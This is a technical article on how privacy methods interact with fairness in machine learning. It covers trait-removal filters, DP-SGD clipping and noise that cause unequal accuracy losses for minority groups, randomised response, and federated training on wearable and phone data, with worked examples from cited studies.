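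Yan and colleagues also report accuracy below 5% on several models that anyone can download, but they do it by adding to the post a string of characters that makes a model refuse to answer. The clues remain in the text, so a human can still use them, and so can a model if an attacker deletes the string. If the attacker guesses whenever the model refuses, the success rate is about 13–16%. The string may stop some automated profiling, but it doesn't remove the trait, so it can't guarantee demographic parity.

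### Where privacy and fairness separate

Even perfect removal provides only demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. If an illness is more common in one group, a useful screening app that raises alarms at the same rate in both must miss a larger share of ill people in that group, give false alarms to a larger share of healthy people in the other, or both.

Equalized odds requires a different condition, I(Y;S | T) = 0, where T is the true outcome. For example, if T is whether someone is ill, Y must be independent of their group, S, both among people who are ill and among people who are healthy. Kairouz and colleagues note that a designer therefore has to know the task in advance, so a single filter can't provide equalized odds for every later use.

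Filtering out a protected trait can improve demographic parity and equalized odds together. On the Adult income records, the rates at which a model predicted a high income for men and women initially differed by 20 percentage points. A filter by Kairouz and colleagues brought this gap close to zero and also reduced the gaps in equalized odds, but accuracy fell from about 84.5% to 79%. About three-quarters of the people in this dataset have a low income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The filter therefore removed more than half of the model's accuracy advantage over that constant guess.

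A filter also protects only the traits its designers chose. Removing sex from motion data may leave age or disability in place. When Kairouz and colleagues hid both sex and family relationship in the Adult data, income predictions were up to 3 points less accurate than when they hid sex alone, at the same level of protection for sex. Protecting each additional trait can reduce accuracy further, especially if the trait is related to the outcome.

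Designers need to know the protected trait for some people to train these filters. This is less intrusive than labelling every customer, since a filter trained on volunteers can run on other people's phones. But DySan also uses the phone owner's sex to choose the best version of the filter, and the edge method has to guess the owner's sex. If the volunteers are few or unusual, the filter may protect other people less well.

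Some uses of data require the protected trait or information closely related to it. In the sleep example, an app given a person's group can predict both groups' averages correctly, while an app without that information is half an hour off for each. Standard formulas for heart disease risk similarly use age and sex. In such cases, removing a trait improves privacy but worsens predictions for the people it describes.

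Car insurance has a milder version of the problem. If group B drives more, mileage reveals something about group membership. A filter has to distort mileage to remove that information, even though high mileage causes more claims. Low-mileage drivers in group B could then lose the lower price that telematics was supposed to give them.

### Allowing a limited leak

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, let Y contain some information about the trait S, as long as I(Y;S) stays below a chosen limit. Within that limit, they look for the Y that keeps the most information about the task. They show that this can help a great deal because, in some cases, removing all information about the trait also removes all other information.

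The night-driving example is such a case. Half of all customers drive at night, and group B makes up 80% of night drivers and 20% of day drivers. Suppose a filter sees only whether someone drives at night, and after reading its output an insurer thinks the customer is a night driver with probability q. The probability that the customer belongs to group B is then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

It stays at 50% only if q is 50%, so an output that reveals nothing about the customer's group also reveals nothing about night driving. A filter could do better if it had the customer's group as an input, but that is the trait it is meant to hide.

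If the phone reports night driving truthfully three-quarters of the time, as in randomised response, a report of "night" raises the probability of group B from 50% to 65%, compared with 80% if the phone always reports truthfully. The information leaked about group membership falls from 0.28 bits to 0.07, and the insurer still learns something about when people drive.

A leak that is small when measured in bits can still lead to unfair decisions. Group B would report "night" 65% of the time and group A 35%, so a surcharge on those reports would still fall on group B much more often. With two equally large groups, even a limit of 0.01 bits allows a gap of up to about 12 percentage points in how often a decision affects each group. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 5 points requires a limit of about 0.002 bits.

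Zamani, Changizi and colleagues derive their results for cases where the designer knows exactly how the data, the trait and the task are related. With sensor data, the designer has to estimate these relationships from samples, and a leak of 0.002 bits would be very hard to measure. The limit also applies to the average leak across people. If one customer in a thousand has a record that reveals the trait with certainty and everyone else's record reveals nothing, the average leak is about 0.001 bits, but that customer has no protection.

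## Does differentially private training cost some groups more accuracy?

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the finished model, which hides whose data a company used to train it. Removing a protected trait from the data doesn't hide this. Differentially private models are usually less accurate, and the loss can be far larger for some groups than for others.

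### How DP-SGD works

A neural network contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training example has a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a few hundred examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

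DP-SGD, the standard private version, adds clipping and noise:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the number of examples and move the parameters a small step against the result.
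6. Repeat, keeping track of the privacy budget spent so far.

For a batch of b examples with gradients gᵢ, the result of step 5 is

(1/b) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Without clipping, one unusual record could move the model by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The noise grows in proportion to the clipping threshold C, so changing C doesn't change ε. It only changes how much clipping distorts the gradients and how much noise training adds to them.

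### Ninety people against ten

A hypothetical sleep app adds the same correction to everyone's estimate. The ideal correction is 0 minutes for 90 people and 10 minutes for the other 10. If the training loss is half the squared error, each person's gradient is the current correction minus their ideal one. At a correction of 1 minute, 90 people have gradients of size 1 that pull it down, and 10 people have gradients of size 9 that pull it up. The gradients in each group total 90 in size and cancel, so the correction stays at 1 minute, the average of the ideal corrections.

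Clipping at 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shrinks the minority's from 9 to 1. The majority's gradients now total 90 against the minority's 10, so the correction falls to one-ninth of a minute, where 90 gradients of 1/9 balance 10 gradients of 1. The majority's error drops from 1 minute to 0.11, while the minority's rises from 9 minutes to 9.89.

As with published counts, the same noise matters more for a small group. After clipping at 1, ten people can add at most 10 to the sum, while 90 people can add up to 90. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, combine the two effects in one formula. For a single batch and a simpler kind of noise, the expected error in the average gradient of a group with n members is at most

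C/(εn) + the average amount by which the group's gradients exceed C.

The table applies this to the sleep app at ε = 1.

| Clipping bound | Majority: noise | Majority: clipping | Minority: noise | Minority: clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Raising the bound to 9 multiplies the noise by nine, but the minority's total error falls from 8.1 to 0.9. The majority's error rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so no single bound is best for both groups.

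### The first experiments

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. They measured fairness by accuracy parity and aimed to keep ε below 10.

| Task | Training data | ε | Larger loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from face photos | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Darker-skinned faces |
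| Positive or negative tweets | 60,000 in standard English, 1,000 in African American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | African American English |
| Type of animal or plant | 60,000 photos in 8 classes of 1,119 to 20,574 | 4.67 | Most small classes |
| Handwritten digits | 500 eights, about 6,000 of each other digit | 6.23 | Eights |

Without differential privacy, the digit model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD, it recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. Clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. Unclipped gradients for eights were large enough to outweigh the noise, and clipped gradients could still slowly improve the model when there was no noise. With both, a random batch of 256 examples contained only two or three eights, and once clipping had shrunk their gradients, the noise was of a similar size.

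The tweet result is weaker evidence about dialect than it seems. To speed up training, the researchers added an emoji to 90% of the tweets, choosing it based on both the tweet's sentiment and its dialect. A model could therefore do well by learning what each emoji meant, and it had only 1,000 examples to learn the emojis used for African American English. The experiment may mostly show that DP-SGD makes rare signals hard to learn.

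Training settings also strongly affect how much accuracy a small group loses. When Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with smaller training steps and a similar budget (ε = 6.55), accuracy on eights fell by 68 points instead of 20, from 92.9% to 24.9%. They then raised the clipping bound while keeping ε the same.

| Clipping bound | Accuracy lost on eights (points) | Accuracy lost on twos (points) |
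|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 32.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the 68-point loss was therefore avoidable at this ε. It came from a clipping bound that was too low for both digits and much too low for eights.

### When the majority loses more

Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict income from two sets of census records, the American Adult data and a Dutch dataset. They used both original datasets and a version of the Dutch data with most of the women removed.

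| Data | Group | People | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% |
| Dutch with fewer women, ε = 3.29 | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 46.6% |

Men were the majority in the Adult data but lost more accuracy than women. They also lost more on the original Dutch data, although the groups were equally large and the ordinary model had been more accurate for men. Women lost more only when they were a minority in the Dutch data, and the model was then less accurate for them than a coin toss. Being in a minority can increase a group's loss of accuracy, but other differences between groups can matter more.

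In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for 69% of men and 89% of women. The private model's results are almost identical, so it seems to have learned very little, and men probably lost more accuracy because more of them have high incomes. Such a model would be useless, but it would nearly satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds because it makes almost the same prediction for everyone.

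This may also be why results depend on the measure of fairness. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested DP-SGD at ε = 5 on six datasets. On the Adult dataset, it widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap. AUC does not depend on the threshold a model uses to separate high incomes from low ones, so a private model can have a similar AUC for men and women and still put nearly everyone in the same income class.

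Speech is somewhat closer to a stream of sensor readings than images or census records are. At ε = 7.51, *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (2024) reports accuracy losses of 3.7% for children under 15, 10.2% for patients aged 15 to 29, and 4.2% to 6.6% for the three older groups. The group that lost most had 162 members, while one of the older groups had only 43, so group size doesn't explain the pattern here either. The age groups may have had different speech disorders, some harder to recognise than others. The differences between groups grew when ε was below 1.

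Demelius and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Hansen and colleagues that found unequal losses in two text datasets and one audio dataset.

### Large gradients and close calls

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out which properties of a group make it lose more accuracy. They used calculus to estimate how much clipping and noise each add to a group's error in a single training step.

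The harm from clipping depends on how far it turns the average gradient away from the direction that helps the group. In the sleep app, the average gradient at 1 minute is zero without clipping and 0.8 with it. A small step of size η against the clipped average lowers the correction by 0.8η. For each person, this raises the measured error by about 9 × 0.8η = 7.2η in the minority and lowers it by 0.8η in the majority.

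Noise can do harm even though it averages to zero, because error usually rises ever more steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. A random push one way then costs more than an equal push the other way saves. If the noise moves each parameter by a random amount with variance s², a group's expected error rises by about

½ × s² × (the sum of the curvatures of the group's error),

where curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as a parameter moves.

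For a simple classifier that estimates the probability p that a person has some condition, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so noise harms borderline predictions roughly five times as much as confident ones. A slightly altered model likewise changes its decision mostly for people close to its dividing line.

The size of a person's inputs can also affect how much accuracy they lose. Doubling all of a person's input values, with the prediction unchanged, doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. In motion data, people who move more forcefully could therefore lose more accuracy, even if they are the majority. Tran and colleagues show that, for one simple type of model and privacy method, noise affects groups equally if their inputs have the same average size. A developer could rescale each group's inputs separately,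 but would then need to know each user's group to make a prediction. Rescaling every recording to the same size works without knowing the group, but discards information about how forcefully the person moves, which the model may need.

The formula for clipping also includes group size, but in the experiments this mattered less than gradient size. Smaller groups often have larger gradients, because a model that has seen few members of a group tends to make large errors on them. This probably happened with the eights. The comparison of clipping between groups assumes a convex error function, meaning one without separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, but the experiments suggest that the conclusions often still apply to them.

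Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, separated two effects of clipping, which shortens the average gradient and changes its direction. Shortening mostly slows training, and larger steps can compensate for it, but changing the direction leads to a different model. They trained digit models without noise, with eights again rare, and let clipping change either only the gradient's length or only its direction. Accuracy on eights was 93.5% when only the length changed and 84.1% when only the direction changed.

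### Repairs and their costs

Xu and colleagues proposed giving each group its own clipping bound. In every batch, their method counts how many of a group's gradients exceed a base bound, adds noise to the counts, and gives a higher bound to groups in which this happens more often. In their digit experiment, the accuracy loss on eights fell from 68.1 points to 4.3, while the loss on twos was 2.8. On the original Adult data, the losses fell to 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women.

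Counting the gradients uses only about 0.01 of ε, but the developer needs to know everyone's group during training, and the groups no longer get equal privacy. Training sets the noise according to the highest bound, so members of groups with lower bounds get more protection than the stated ε requires. If the minority's bound is twice the majority's, then by the researchers' reasoning the majority gets protection equivalent to half the stated ε, while the minority gets only the protection that the stated ε guarantees.

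Simply giving small groups more weight worked badly. On the digit data, it made the groups' accuracy losses equal at 15.1 points, but overall accuracy fell further than with ordinary DP-SGD. On the original Adult data, it changed nothing, because men's larger accuracy loss was not due to small group size.

Esipova and colleagues developed DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method that doesn't need group labels. It multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes. In the sleep app, dividing every gradient by 9 leaves 90 gradients of 1/9 against 10 gradients of 1, so the correction stays at 1 minute. The method clips any gradient that is still too long and adjusts the factor during training using a noisy count of large gradients. This count adds almost nothing to ε.

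The table shows accuracy in their tests on digits (ε = 5.90) and on recognising gender in celebrity photos (ε = 2.49). In the celebrity photos, faces with glasses were rarer and harder to classify.

| Method | Twos | Eights | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Group-specific clipping | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
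| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt did best for all four groups, though accuracy on eights still fell by almost 19 points. Group-specific clipping reduced it by 25 points here, much more than the 4 points Xu and colleagues had measured.

Part of the gain may come from a better clipping bound. Dividing every gradient by 9 and then clipping at 1 is the same as ordinary DP-SGD with a bound of 9 and steps one-ninth as long. In their image experiments, Esipova and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD at a bound of 1, where Xu and colleagues had found the largest losses. A higher fixed bound might have narrowed the difference, although the new method finds a suitable bound by itself.

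An alternative is to tune DP-SGD. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that private training need not harm fairness if developers choose settings for the private model instead of reusing those that worked without privacy. Demelius and colleagues tested this with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning often gave a better compromise between accuracy and fairness than reusing the non-private settings, but it didn't reliably remove the unequal losses. They also concluded that DPSGD-Global-Adapt may not be robust to changes in settings. However, the highest clipping bound they tried was 1, and in the digit experiment the large improvements came from bounds of 2 to 5. A wider search might have found better settings, but suitable bounds differ between datasets, so the digit result doesn't refute their conclusion.

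Tuning also reduces privacy, because each trial run trains on the same people's data and the choice of the best run can reveal something about them. An ε that covers only the final run therefore understates the risk.

The newest fix, from *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026), also requires knowing people's groups. It adjusts both a group's clipping bound and how often training samples from that group. Sampling a group more often gives it more weight but normally weakens its members' privacy, which a lower clipping bound can offset. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report substantially higher accuracy for the worst-off group than earlier private methods achieved, with no loss of average accuracy.

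All these methods compare a private model with an ordinary one. If the ordinary model is already unfair to a group, even a method that worked perfectly would leave the private model just as unfair.

### A limit on how much privacy can change fairness

With enough data, the difference between a private and an ordinary model should shrink. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove this for some models. The noise needed to hide one record gets smaller as the number of records grows, so the private model ends up close to the ordinary one. Two models with nearly the same parameters can disagree only about people near the dividing line. The change in a group's fairness is therefore, with high probability, at most

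K × √p / (nε),

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of records. K is smaller if the model is confident about most people in each group. The result holds for demographic parity, equalized odds and accuracy parity.

The researchers calculated the limit for simple classifiers at ε = 1. With 182,339 celebrity photos, each described by 39 features, privacy could change any of the three measures by at most 9.75 percentage points. With 1.5 million US census records, the limit was 0.26 points. The private models they trained stayed well within these limits. The limit applies to improvements too, so if the ordinary model is very unfair, adding privacy can't make it much fairer.

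The proof doesn't apply to neural networks because it requires a strongly convex error function, one with a single lowest point and sides at least as steep as a parabola's. Even if the formula did apply, the network in the first digit experiment, which had 431,000 parameters, would need about 100 times as many records as a model with 39 parameters for the same limit, all else being equal.

Nichani and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion because they ask a different question. Mangold and colleagues assume that the noise shrinks as the data grows. Nichani and colleagues add noise to the data itself, where it stays the same size however many people take part. Their measure of how well the data separates two outcomes is called Chernoff information. If a single measurement follows a bell curve with the same variance v for both outcomes, and the averages for the two outcomes are a distance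 d apart, the Chernoff information is d²/(8v). Noise with variance η² lowers it to

d² / (8(v + η²)).

The table uses their three artificial examples and adds noise with a variance of 1. Higher numbers mean the outcomes are easier to tell apart.

| Example | Group P: before → after | Group Q: before → after | Gap: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.76 → 4.93 | 4.50 → 1.05 | 1.26 → 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 11.52 → 0.68 | 11.10 → 0.30 |
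| 3 | 5.23 → 2.20 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 4.89 → 2.10 |

Noise does the most damage where the outcomes differ by a small but very consistent amount, as in group Q in the first two examples. This damage widens the gap in example 1, where group Q started worse off, and almost closes it in example 2, where group Q started better off. With still more noise, the gap in example 1 slowly shrinks, while the gap in example 2 reaches zero and then grows slightly. In example 3, both groups lose information and the gap narrows steadily.

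These calculations assume that the two outcomes are equally common in each group and that each group has its own classifier, trained on unlimited data. They therefore leave out the problem of small groups, which caused the large losses on eights. They are more relevant to noise that a device adds to its readings than to DP-SGD. For real data, the researchers estimate Chernoff information with a neural network, but with 10,000 examples per outcome, its estimates became clearly too high beyond about 30 inputs. Even after Google condensed SensorFM's embeddings to 50 numbers, they might be too large for this method.

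### Protecting a person instead of a reading

In most of these experiments, each person supplied one record, or the researchers treated each image as a separate record. A watch may supply thousands of readings from the same person, and the privacy budgets for those readings add up, as they do for trips in phone records.

Suppose each person contributes 10,000 readings, and a developer trains a model with ε = 1 per reading. The guarantee for a whole person could be as weak as ε = 10,000, which provides no meaningful protection. To guarantee ε = 1 per person this way, the developer would need ε = 0.0001 per reading.

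This largely removes the benefit of having so many readings. In Mangold and colleagues' formula, n × ε becomes 10 million × 0.0001 = 1,000, the same as for 1,000 people who each supply one record at ε = 1. In their experiments at ε = 1, the limit became useful only with about 100,000 records. The proof also assumes independent records, but a person's heart rate at 10:01 is very similar to her heart rate at 10:00.

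Some wearable models come closer to meeting these assumptions. A developer could freeze a large model like SensorFM and privately train only a small linear formula on its output. That formula has few parameters and can have a strongly convex error function. But SensorFM's 13,985 labelled volunteers are far fewer than 100,000, and training the formula privately would not protect the data of the five million people used to train the large model.

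Clipping each person's total contribution protects people better than clipping each reading. In every round, the developer samples people instead of readings, combines each person's readings into one proposed change to the model, clips that change and adds noise. Someone who supplies 10,000 readings then has the same maximum influence as someone who supplies 100, whereas clipping each reading would allow them 100 times as much. This could help people who wear a watch only occasionally. Larger groups still have more influence, however, and a group of 50 people counts as only 50 even if they supply millions of readings, so noise can easily hide what is distinctive about the group.

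Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested per-person clipping on a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, using data from 80,000 users who averaged 247 posts each. The private model was less accurate than an ordinary one for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about equally accurate for people with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with very small ones. The last result is misleading, because those users wrote mostly emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single marker that was easy to predict. For everyone else, the private model relied more on very common words, because posts with rarer words led to larger proposed changes to the model, which clipping then shrank.

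This test also gave participants hardly any privacy. By the researchers' formula, the noise was about 1% of the largest change one person could make, compared with 80% in their digit experiment. They acknowledge that ε was higher than in their other tests. The results therefore mostly show the effect of clipping, and noise strong enough to protect participants could cause larger accuracy losses or distribute them differently among groups.

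## What changes when noise or training moves to the device?

A developer who uses DP-SGD normally holds everyone's raw data, so customers have to trust the developer, and anyone who breaks into its servers gets the true readings. Data from connected devices can also leak before it reaches the developer. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of smart-meter readings, which pass through a gateway on their way to a cloud service. If the device protects the data before sending it, the protection covers every later stage.

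A device can randomise data before sending it, as in local differential privacy, or keep the data and help train a model on it, as in federated learning.

### Randomising traits before training

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, tested randomisation on three tables: the Adult income records, public health insurance in Texas, and law students' bar exam results. They randomised four sensitive traits in each training set and left the other columns unchanged. They tested the resulting models on records without noise, so the noise protected only the people in the training data.

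For a trait with k possible values, randomised response reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The researchers tested this and six other methods. Without noise, women in the Adult dataset got favourable predictions 44% as often as men. At ε = 0.25, this rose to about 48%, while accuracy fell by only about 1%.

That is a small gain for scrambling four traits almost completely, probably because columns such as occupation still contain a lot of information about gender. On the Texas data, the noise also widened the accuracy gap between groups from 17 points to about 30, with the model more accurate for the group the researchers treat as disadvantaged.

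Budgets add up across traits, so the researchers had to divide ε among the four. The usual way is to give each trait an equal share. They proposed shares in proportion to the number of values a trait can take:

εⱼ = ε × kⱼ / Σ kᵢ.

The table applies both rules to Adult at a total of ε = 8, using randomised response.

| Trait | Possible values | Equal split: ε | Equal split: true reports | Proportional split: ε | Proportional split: true reports |
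|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 53% |
| Race | 5 | 2 | 65% | 0.33 | 26% |
| Native country | 41 | 2 | 16% | 2.69 | 27% |
| Age | 74 | 2 | 9% | 4.85 | 64% |

On Adult, Arcolezi and colleagues found that the proportional split kept fairness slightly better at every ε they tried, up to 50, while the improvement with equal shares disappeared at high ε. Judging from the table, this is probably because the proportional split makes gender, the trait they used to measure fairness, almost random. It does this by protecting age much less, so someone who worried mainly about age discrimination might prefer equal shares.

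### Why scrambling a trait narrows the gap

Suppose 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical records apart from their group. In the training data, 70 of those from A and 40 of those from B repaid. A model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay will approve all the applicants from A and reject all those from B.

Now each phone reports the true group with probability p. The people who report B are a mixture, and their repayment rate is

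0.4p + 0.7(1 − p).

This is above 50% if p is below two-thirds, which means ε is below ln 2 (about 0.7). The model then approves everyone, and the gap disappears because the reported group no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones.

If only 60 of A and 30 of B had repaid, the same noise would make the model reject everyone. The gap would also disappear, but this time group A would lose its loans and group B would gain nothing.

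*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that varied how common the favourable outcome was, for instance by moving the threshold for a "high" income in the Adult data from $10,000 to $50,000. When favourable outcomes were common, noise mostly raised the rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. When they were rare, it mostly lowered the rate for the advantaged group. A company that gives discounts to only a few customers should therefore expect noise to narrow the gap mostly by taking discounts away from the advantaged group.

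The loan example also shows how accuracy parity can worsen. In the first case, accuracy stays at 70% for group A but falls from 60% to 40% for group B, because B's defaulters now get loans. In the second, accuracy stays at 70% for B but falls from 60% to 40% for A, which resembles the Texas result. Makhlouf and colleagues add that noise can create an accuracy gap where the original model had almost none.

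In one dataset, adding strong noise to the protected trait alone cut the gap in favourable predictions from 23 points to 15. Adding noise to several traits removed the gap, because the other traits had acted as proxies for the protected one.

A phone can randomise several traits separately, or it can treat every combination of them as one value of a single large trait. The four Adult traits in the table have 30,340 combinations, so a phone that combined them would report the true combination only 9% of the time at ε = 8. In the experiments, combining worked slightly better when the traits were closely related, and separate noise worked better when they were not, but under strong privacy the choice made little difference.

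### When the gap changes direction

In *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024) proved theorems about this mechanism for a single binary trait. Among people whose other data is identical, noise can shrink the gap but can't widen or reverse it. The same holds for the overall gap if the other data contains no proxies for the trait and the original model never favours A for some records and B for others.

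When other data act as proxies for group membership, the overall gap between groups can reverse. In an invented example, an insurer gives a discount to all motorway drivers but only to those city drivers who belong to group A. City drivers make up 80% of A and 40% of B, so all of A and 60% of B get the discount. If noise hides the group and the model classifies all city drivers as too risky, only 20% of A gets the discount, compared with 60% of B. The gap is still 40 points, but it now disadvantages group A. In one of the researchers' artificial datasets, a 39-point gap turned into a 46-point gap in the other direction.

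Their results on real data were mostly favourable. In Compas, a set of criminal risk scores from Florida, the gap between Black defendants and others fell from 21 points to 15. Among law students, the gap between Black students and others fell from 13 points to 9. The results on German credit records were unstable because the original data did not consistently favour the same group.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi also note that ε = 0 is equivalent to deleting the trait. Randomising a trait is therefore a milder form of deleting it. In the earlier insurance example, deleting sex from the model left $72 of a $200 gap. The advantage of randomising is that an auditor can still estimate gaps from the noisy answers.

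### The fairest noise for a given ε

Ordinary randomised response reports a person's true group with the same probability for both groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, asked whether a different rule could improve fairness more at the same ε. They minimised the difference in favourable outcomes between people who report one group and people who report the other.

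Pure coin tosses would reduce this difference to zero but make the reports useless. The researchers therefore considered only rules whose privacy level is exactly ε, not stronger. For a trait with two values, the best rule is

- members of the larger group report the truth with probability 1/2
- members of the smaller group report the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2.

At ε = 1, members of the smaller group report their group truthfully 82% of the time, compared with 73% under ordinary randomised response. This doesn't expose them more, because so many people from the larger group also claim to belong to the smaller one. If the smaller group is 20% of customers, only 29% of the people who report belonging to it actually do, compared with 40% under ordinary randomised response. A true 20-point gap in outcomes then appears as 4.1 points in the data instead of 6.4.

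No such formula exists for traits with more than two values, but a computer can search for the best rule that keeps the share of false reports within a set limit.

A smaller gap in the training data doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that it produces one, as measured by demographic parity, but their proof relies on three conditions that ordinary training doesn't ensure: the models being compared must be equally accurate, make favourable predictions as often as favourable outcomes occur, and be unable to become fairer without losing accuracy.

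The tests were still encouraging, though the gains were mostly small. At ε = 1 and the same accuracy, the researchers' rule left a smaller gap in favourable predictions than FairProjection, which adjusts a finished model's predictions (11.0 points compared with 11.5 on Adult, and 24.3 compared with 26.8 on Compas). On German credit data, the rule was more accurate than a method that reweights training examples (76.3% compared with 70.4%), but its average gap in true- and false-positive rates was larger (20.6 points compared with 17.2). On the law students' data, it nearly halved the gaps between men and women at high ε, where privacy is weak.

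Their main comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, a model trained without the trait. Most of the tests also gave the finished model people's true traits. A car insurer that is not allowed to use sex could not run such a model.

### Noise on sensor readings

All four studies randomised traits that have their own column in a table. A watch's readings have no column for sex, but a model can infer it from them. If an app asks for a user's sex and randomises the answer, a model can probably use the readings to recover most of the information the noise removed. Adding people's true traits hardly improved most predictions by SensorFM's largest version, so randomising those traits would hardly change those predictions either, and any gain in fairness would probably be tiny.

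To hide a trait that the readings reveal, the phone has to randomise the readings, which lowers accuracy far more. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by adding Laplace noise to motion data. On their second dataset, identification fell to chance only at ε = 0.1, where activity recognition was 13.6–32.9%. A model this inaccurate may treat groups equally, but it would not be useful.

Moderate noise can widen a gap, as in one of Nichani and colleagues' artificial examples. Suppose a phone detects stumbles from the strength of a jolt. A stumble raises the reading by an average of 5 units in group A but only 2.5 in group B, whose members move less forcefully. The sensor's own random error has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If errors follow a bell curve and stumbles are as common as ordinary steps, the best possible detector for each group has the following accuracy.

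| Standard deviation of sensor error and added noise | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no added noise) | 99% | 89% | 10 points |
| 2 | 89% | 73% | 16 points |
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

As noise increases, the gap first grows, because the noise hides group B's weaker signal sooner, and then shrinks as the detector gets close to guessing for everyone. Adding noise to ordinary readings can therefore have the opposite effect to the favourable one found when noise was added to traits. The same could happen to older people in fall detection or to people with darker skin in optical sensing, although none of the four studies tested sensor data.

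### A round of federated training

Federated learning avoids adding this much noise to each reading. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, mention Google's keyboard, which uses it to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri, which uses it to recognise who is speaking. A typical round works like this:

1. The server chooses some phones and sends them the current model.
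2. Each phone trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. If the design includes differential privacy, the phone clips its gradients and adds noise to them.
4. The phone sends back its new parameters but not its data.
5. The server averages the parameters and begins the next round.

The standard method, FedAvg, weights each phone by its amount of data. If phone i has nᵢ of the n examples and returns parameters wᵢ, the new model is

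w = Σ (nᵢ/n) × wᵢ.

Weighting users by how much data they supply favours heavy users. For example, a sleep app might have 20 users who have each worn a watch for 300 nights and 80 who have each worn one for 25. The first group supplies 6,000 nights and the second 2,000, so a fifth of the users get three-quarters of the weight. If the ideal correction is 0 minutes for heavy users and 10 for light users, the weighted average is 2.5 minutes, which is 7.5 minutes too low for the 80 light users. Weighting each person equally would give a correction of 8 minutes.

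Equal weights also have a drawback, because they count an update based on 25 nights as much as a more reliable one based on 300. But if wearing habits differ between groups, as they did between men and women in My Heart Counts, weighting updates by data volume can make the model reflect that difference.

### Old phones

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains that cheaper devices may lack the memory or speed to train a complex model, so servers often exclude them from the start or drop them when they miss a deadline. Device quality often correlates strongly with the owner's social and economic position.

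The phone people own also correlates with how they move. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) followed 53,253 phones of 178 models in a European capital for two weeks. They sorted the models into three tiers by age, price and computing speed. Top-tier phones cost on average almost six times as much as bottom-tier ones, and their owners travelled more widely and less predictably.

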